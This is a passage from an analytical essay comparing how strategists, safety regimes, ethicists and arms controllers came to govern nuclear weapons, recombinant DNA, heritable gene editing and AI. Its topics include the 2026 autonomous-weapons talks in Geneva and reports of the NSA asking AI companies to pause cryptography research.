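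Without a text, "involved" could mean that an officer approves every target or only that someone switches the system on. Compliance with even a clear text would be hard to verify, because a software update can remove the officer from the process without changing the weapon's appearance. The Shenzhen understanding gives commanders no rule to follow on its own, but it may still help if officials use the new dialogue to define its terms.

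### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further human instruction. Diplomats have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and in 1995 banned lasers designed to blind people. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

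In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The United States also opposed binding rules and had suggested a five-year route to a voluntary agreement.

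On 21 November, after an all-night session, the parties settled on a compromise. Experts will draw up international rules over the next two years, but the parties did not decide whether the rules will be binding. Journalists described this both as the start of rule-making and as a failure. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) took the gloomier view and blamed the big arms producers for weakening the agreement. Both descriptions are fair, because drafting a text is an advance on discussing whether to have one, but Russia and the United States can still refuse to make it law in 2028.

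The majority could write its own treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in 1997. That would bind the countries that already wanted it and might gradually shame others. The approach has limits, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Stigma might work better against autonomous weapons, because many more countries make and buy them, but an army under attack would find them hard to give up.

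### The NSA and cryptography research

The US National Security Agency (NSA) may have intervened in AI research much more quickly than diplomats did. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government during 2026 that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had reportedly not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

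On 3 December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the results.

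In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Three days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

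If the reports are right, the NSA was claiming jurisdiction in Abbott's sense. It treated a mathematical discovery as a national security matter, which made the agency the natural judge of who should work on it. It had the expertise to support the claim, since VandeHei considers it the only federal agency able to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He also reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". That would be more power than any AI ethics board or outside evaluator has had, and the public cannot check how officials use it.

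The NSA has tried something similar before. In 1977 one of its employees warned a society of engineers that publishing cryptography research might break arms export law. From 1981 the agency ran a voluntary scheme to review academic papers before publication. Public research continued, and much of the encryption behind online banking came from it.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, who helped found modern cryptography, objected to a slowdown. She favoured careful disclosure, but argued that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In this case two companies had found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could. Szilard's secrecy over graphite misled German physicists in 1940, so silence can sometimes delay rivals. But banks, hospitals and governments will need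 years to replace vulnerable encryption, and they need to know which systems to replace first. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it can use a weakness to spy on targets who don't know about it.

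## Why different technologies got different institutions

In the 1970s, the people who wrote the rules for recombinant DNA were mostly biologists. By December 2026, ethicists, evaluators, strategists, diplomats and an intelligence agency were all working on the dangers of AI. Writers on these technologies have explained such differences in five ways: the technology itself, who pays for advice, which profession raises the alarm, rivalry between states together with the timing of the debate, and the precedents people had in mind. Each explanation fits some of the history, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where they conflict.

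### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that a technology's properties determine who works on its dangers. Governments want strategists for a weapon that could win a war, and arms controllers can limit that weapon if its main parts are large or rare enough to be counted. The obvious experts are specialists in containment if an organism might escape, and ethicists if a procedure alters a child who never agreed to it.

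Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by how dangerous they are, whether they have military as well as civilian uses, how hard each field is to enter, and whether anyone can control the physical resources they depend on. Vermeer thinks an international regime like the nuclear one may suit AI that could do great harm and needs scarce equipment, while rules like those for genetic engineering may suit dangerous AI that many people can build.

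According to the patron explanation, experts work on the problems their patrons need solved. An air force choosing bases wants to know how its bombers would survive an attack. A health department that approves experiments wants rules its staff can apply, and Evans used this need to explain the principles of American bioethics. If the patron explanation is right, experts' questions should change when the patron changes, even if the technology stays the same.

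Scientists may also keep control of a danger by describing it as one they already know how to handle, as Hurlbut and Jasanoff argued about Asilomar in Issues in Science and Technology. If so, we would expect insiders to run the safety regime and leave ethics and weapons off the agenda. The same argument can explain why scientists sometimes pay for ethics. The Human Genome Project's ethics budget was partly a way to protect the rest of the project. The article quotes James Watson, who feared that critics would take a delay in setting up the ethics programme as evidence that he was "a closet eugenicist".

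States that fear each other are unlikely to leave a powerful weapon to a committee of scientists. Rivalry should therefore produce strategic studies first, and arms control only when both sides think they would gain from limits. Timing also matters, because people can pause or ban a technology fairly easily if they debate it before anyone uses it, but a ban is much harder once companies and armies depend on it.

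Finally, people who have to act quickly may copy the last arrangement that seemed to work. If so, we would expect new institutions to have borrowed vocabulary and procedures from earlier ones, including some that suited the old technology better than the new one.

### Predictions and outcomes

| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Heritable editing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual form** | Strategic studies, then arms control | Safety regime | Ethics field, with national bans | All four |
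| Technology | Strategic studies and arms control | Safety regime, plus arms control | Ethics field | All four |
| Patron | Strategic studies | Safety regime | Ethics field | All four |
| Profession | Safety regime run by physicists | Safety regime | Safety regime run by biologists | Safety regime run by developers |
| Rivalry and timing | Strategic studies, then arms control | Pause, then domestic rules | Pause or national bans | Strategic studies, plus rules for products in use |
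| Precedent | Little to copy | Safety regime, copied from tumour virus laboratories | Safety regime, copied from Asilomar | All four |

The explanation based on profession fits the cases worst. Nuclear physicists raised the alarm first, but civilian strategists soon led the debate. The biologists who worried about edited embryos invited ethicists to their first retreat. Precedent also fails to explain the response to embryo editing, because the biologists copied the Asilomar meeting but not its containment levels. Patronage explains RAND but not the early arms control community, which relied on an industrialist and a small foundation to pay for important meetings.

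The technology explanation comes closest to fitting every case, but it is also the easiest to adjust to fit them after the fact. Vermeer lists genetic engineering as having no dual use, and explains in a note that this describes policy at the time of the 1975 conference. In another note, Vermeer excludes biological weapons because an international norm already prohibits them. These choices are sensible for a short report, but they reflect how people had divided up the subject. The techniques themselves were useful for weapons, as one Soviet biologist was telling his country's leaders in the early 1970s.

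Physical properties also leave a good deal for governments to decide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that it is easier to recognise a missile silo than to tell whether a fermenter is making beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

In early 1963, when the superpowers were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government based its number on how much doubt it was willing to accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed on-site inspections.

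Daley places the data centres that train AI between missile silos and fermenters in how easily they can be monitored. Inspectors who learned enough to tell a forbidden project from a commercial one would also learn secrets worth stealing, so better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Monitoring also can't give governments an interest in restraint if they don't already have one.

### One biology, two sets of rules

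Biology is the best case for separating the effect of a technology's properties from other explanations, because the same organisms came under both a treaty and laboratory committees. Diplomats took on the problem of weapons, while biologists worked to prevent accidents, even though the danger from an attack or an accident depends on how well an organism survives, spreads and causes disease. If those properties had determined the institutions, the same experts would probably have dealt with both.

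The Biological Weapons Convention was opened for signature in 1972, three years before the Asilomar conference, and gave the organisers a reason to leave weapons out. This helped to keep recombinant DNA safety separate from biological arms control. The anthrax letters of 2001 persuaded the US government to fund work on deliberate misuse, although microbes were no more dangerous than before. Who funded the work and which professions took it up explain this history better than the technology does.

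The Oviedo Convention shows that a treaty need not be arms control. Its rule against heritable genetic changes has no inspectors, as the rivalry explanation predicts for a rule with no military stakes. The technology explanation fits less well, because governments wrote the rule in 1997, long before CRISPR. The Council of Europe had been writing human rights into treaties since 1950, so precedent probably mattered too.

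Early debate about a technology seems to help restrain it mainly when no rival has a strong reason to go ahead. The General Advisory Committee debated the hydrogen bomb before anyone had built one, which should have made restraint easier, but Truman went ahead because the Russians could build it too. The biologists who oppose mirror life also spoke early, and so far no group is known to be trying to make it. Unlike with the hydrogen bomb, governments have little military reason to want mirror bacteria.

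### When the patron changes

Evans's *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics* divides American bioethics into four kinds of work: reviewing research on people, advising hospitals about patients, advising on public policy, and persuading the public. A review board cannot legally define autonomy for itself, and a university that ignored the Belmont principles could lose its federal research money. Theologians take little part in review boards but have plenty to contribute to public debate, where no official needs a rule to apply.

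The same technologies come up in both places, so the technology cannot explain the difference. Some of the difference may come from self-selection, because people who enjoy arguing about the purpose of medicine have little reason to join a committee that won't discuss it. Patrons can also lose interest. Evans writes in *The History and Future of Bioethics* that policymakers became less inclined to take bioethicists' advice, and that many observers came to see the debates as party politics.

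AI as a whole is a poor test of these explanations, even though it has attracted every type of institution. It has many uses, many buyers, rival developers and a long list of precedents, so most of the explanations predict several types at once. Comparing individual bodies within AI is more informative. Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its agenda in 2025, although AI models were still biased. European officials, who had a different legal task, kept working on rules for biased hiring software.

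Adler argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that arms control theory began among American experts, and patrons may also help explain why. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons and each feared the other, so neither the technology nor the rivalry can explain why Americans developed the theory first. The United States had private foundations and research organisations that could pay civilians to think about nuclear war outside the armed forces, and the Soviet Union had far fewer of them. The comparison is uncertain because Soviet experts may have written secret papers that nobody outside the country has read.

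A patron cannot always get the controls it wants, as the American government found with encryption. Vermeer recounts that national security officials at first persuaded academics and companies to accept controls, but that agreement faded once banks, shops and hospitals needed secure connections. In 1996 the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and within a few years the government had removed most of its export restrictions.

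The government had the money, expertise and legal power to control encryption, but encryption is mostly mathematics and software, so there was very little to physically lock up and determined foreigners could get it anyway. The controls probably slowed its spread, but American companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and some products kept deliberately weakened encryption. As late as 2023, researchers found related flaws in a radio standard that public safety organisations use.

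### Lessons from nuclear history

The fullest evidence on precedent is the review by Hatz of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports, using terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" together with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up their references. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. The works cover four problem areas:

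- **The early development of a powerful technology.** One study argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI secrets would leak too. Developers who put off safety work until they were close to success would then have little time for it before rivals caught up.
- **International security.** One model combines an arms race with a race for patents. It finds that investing in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to use immature systems sooner.
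- **International institutions and agreements.** Many works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, though most of them stress the limits of that model. Another proposes an "NPT+", under which only some states would have advanced AI and would share its benefits.
- **Domestic safety rules.** One proposal adapts nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator pay for an accident up to a limit and requires insurance.

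Hatz found that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can use the precise terms of deterrence theory to describe how an AI race is unlike a nuclear one. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead, and learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. Because American officials seriously proposed international ownership of uranium in 1946, a researcher can now propose international control of AI chips without sounding absurd.

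This account of how researchers use the analogy is convincing, but it cannot show that the analogy leads to better policy. The selection rules probably also excluded some critics of the analogy, since an article that simply rejected the comparison might not have studied a nuclear case closely or recommended anything.

The review also provides evidence against the idea that people just copy the last thing that worked. Early studies mostly looked at the 1940s, when scientists were trying to prevent a weapon that did not yet exist. More recent studies look at treaties, inspections and the regulation of operating plants. Researchers seem to pick the part of nuclear history that matches their current problem, which suggests that something other than precedent guides the choice.

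Familiarity is sometimes part of the reason a technology gets a particular institution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on the example of nuclear arms control, partly because of the scale of the danger and partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. It leaves out chemical weapons treaties and telecommunications standards to keep the argument simple. Using a simple, familiar example makes sense in a short paper, but simplicity and familiarity are poor reasons to choose an institution.

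### Asilomar as a template

Scientists have copied Asilomar much more literally, sometimes meeting in the same building. According to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, "no scientific controversy is complete without calls" for a similar conference. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) sets out three competing memories of the 1975 meeting identified by the historian Luis Campos: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, and an elite's attempt to avoid regulation. People who propose another Asilomar usually have the first of these in mind.

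By 2000, many of the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference had concluded that its model no longer suited biotechnology. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a meeting they attended that year, organised by Alexander Capron, a lawyer who had spoken at Asilomar. They thought opinion had become too divided for a consensus and scientists had too much money at stake to regulate themselves credibly. They recommended including a wider range of people, and the organisers of the 2015 retreat on gene editing did so.

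In March 2010 nearly 200 experts met at Asilomar for five days to discuss geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. *On Asilomars*, by the legal scholar Hank Greely, lists their five recommendations, which included open research and public consent. As far as Greely could tell, the experts did not explicitly call for a pause. He also counts some partial copies of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, such as scientists' near-universal rejection of human cloning, which involved no formal moratorium or meeting. He thinks there are too few examples to judge whether the method works.

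Ten years later, in November 2025, Greely and the neuroscientist Sergiu Pasca brought 70 people to Asilomar to discuss neural organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports that scientists, ethicists and patient advocates largely agreed on what oversight should do, such as monitoring the field continuously and giving researchers practical guidance. But the meeting did not create a body to do this, and the report says that "funders hold the key."

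Recombinant DNA researchers paused their work before meeting at Asilomar, but the Future of Life Institute reversed that order, publishing its Asilomar principles for AI in 2017 and calling for a pause in a 2023 open letter. Blue and Hogan argue that the 2017 process excluded the public, strengthened industry's control of AI policy, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority. Their complaint about the public is fair, since attendance was by invitation. Their complaint about industry fits the 2023 letter less well, because the institute used it to ask companies to stop some of their most valuable work and governments to step in if they didn't.

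Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) offers an explanation from the philosophy of language for why these copies had so much less effect than the original. In 1975 scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into a rule. The 27 entreaties from the 2025 anniversary meeting are requests to other people, so they gave regulators no commitment to turn into a rule.

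A promise is not enough without enforcement, and no major funder enforced the 2017 AI principles. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy lies in its approach to self-regulation rather than in its specific rules. People have also copied that approach, although Asilomar got most of its force from the rules and the NIH's grants.

### Limits of the comparison

Four main cases are too few to test five explanations properly, especially when the person writing the predictions already knows the outcomes. The cases also influenced each other. Berg and Baltimore took part in the debates on both recombinant DNA and gene editing, and AI companies borrowed the idea of containment levels. Similar institutions therefore do not prove similar causes. As Hatz notes, historians cannot rerun the 1940s without a Cold War to see what would have happened.

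All four cases began with a warning from insiders, which may be why they produced visible expert communities. Vermeer also discusses the internet, whose early developers worried about privacy and security but did not foresee serious dangers to human safety. Engineers governed it through open technical standards, and experts on its wider harms emerged much later.

Most of the sources are American or describe American events, which probably makes federal agencies and private foundations look more typical than they are. Britain, for instance, regulated embryo research without a large profession of bioethicists. Histories written from Soviet or Chinese archives might give soldiers and party officials a bigger role.

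Institutions that closed early are also hard to find. Google's advisory council is famous because it collapsed publicly, but most failed committees probably left at most a few letters. Patrons may therefore seem more important than they were, because groups with money tend to last long enough for historians to notice them.

### How the explanations combine

The explanations mostly account for different parts of the outcome, and none is sufficient alone. The technology and the rivalry between states ruled out some institutions, since inspectors could not count microbes and neither superpower would have left nuclear weapons to a university committee. Several institutions were usually still possible, and patrons had the most influence over which questions experts worked on and whether anyone had to follow their advice. Precedent mainly affected the design of the institutions, such as whether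 they used safety levels, principles or hotlines.

The profession explanation fails as a general theory, but it explains well what a body leaves off its agenda. Professions can also help create their own patrons, so the patron is not always an independent cause. The biologists of 1974 asked the NIH for a committee and got one, and arms controllers gained a government agency in 1961. A group is more likely to find a patron if it speaks early and proposes something an official can easily adopt.

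Outside evaluators of AI now depend mostly on private donors and on the companies' permission. The patron explanation also implies that if governments begin to pay these evaluators, they will probably spend more time on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which already worry security officials, and less on the more speculative dangers that donors care about. If they keep studying the same questions after that funding begins, patrons matter less than the history of bioethics suggests.
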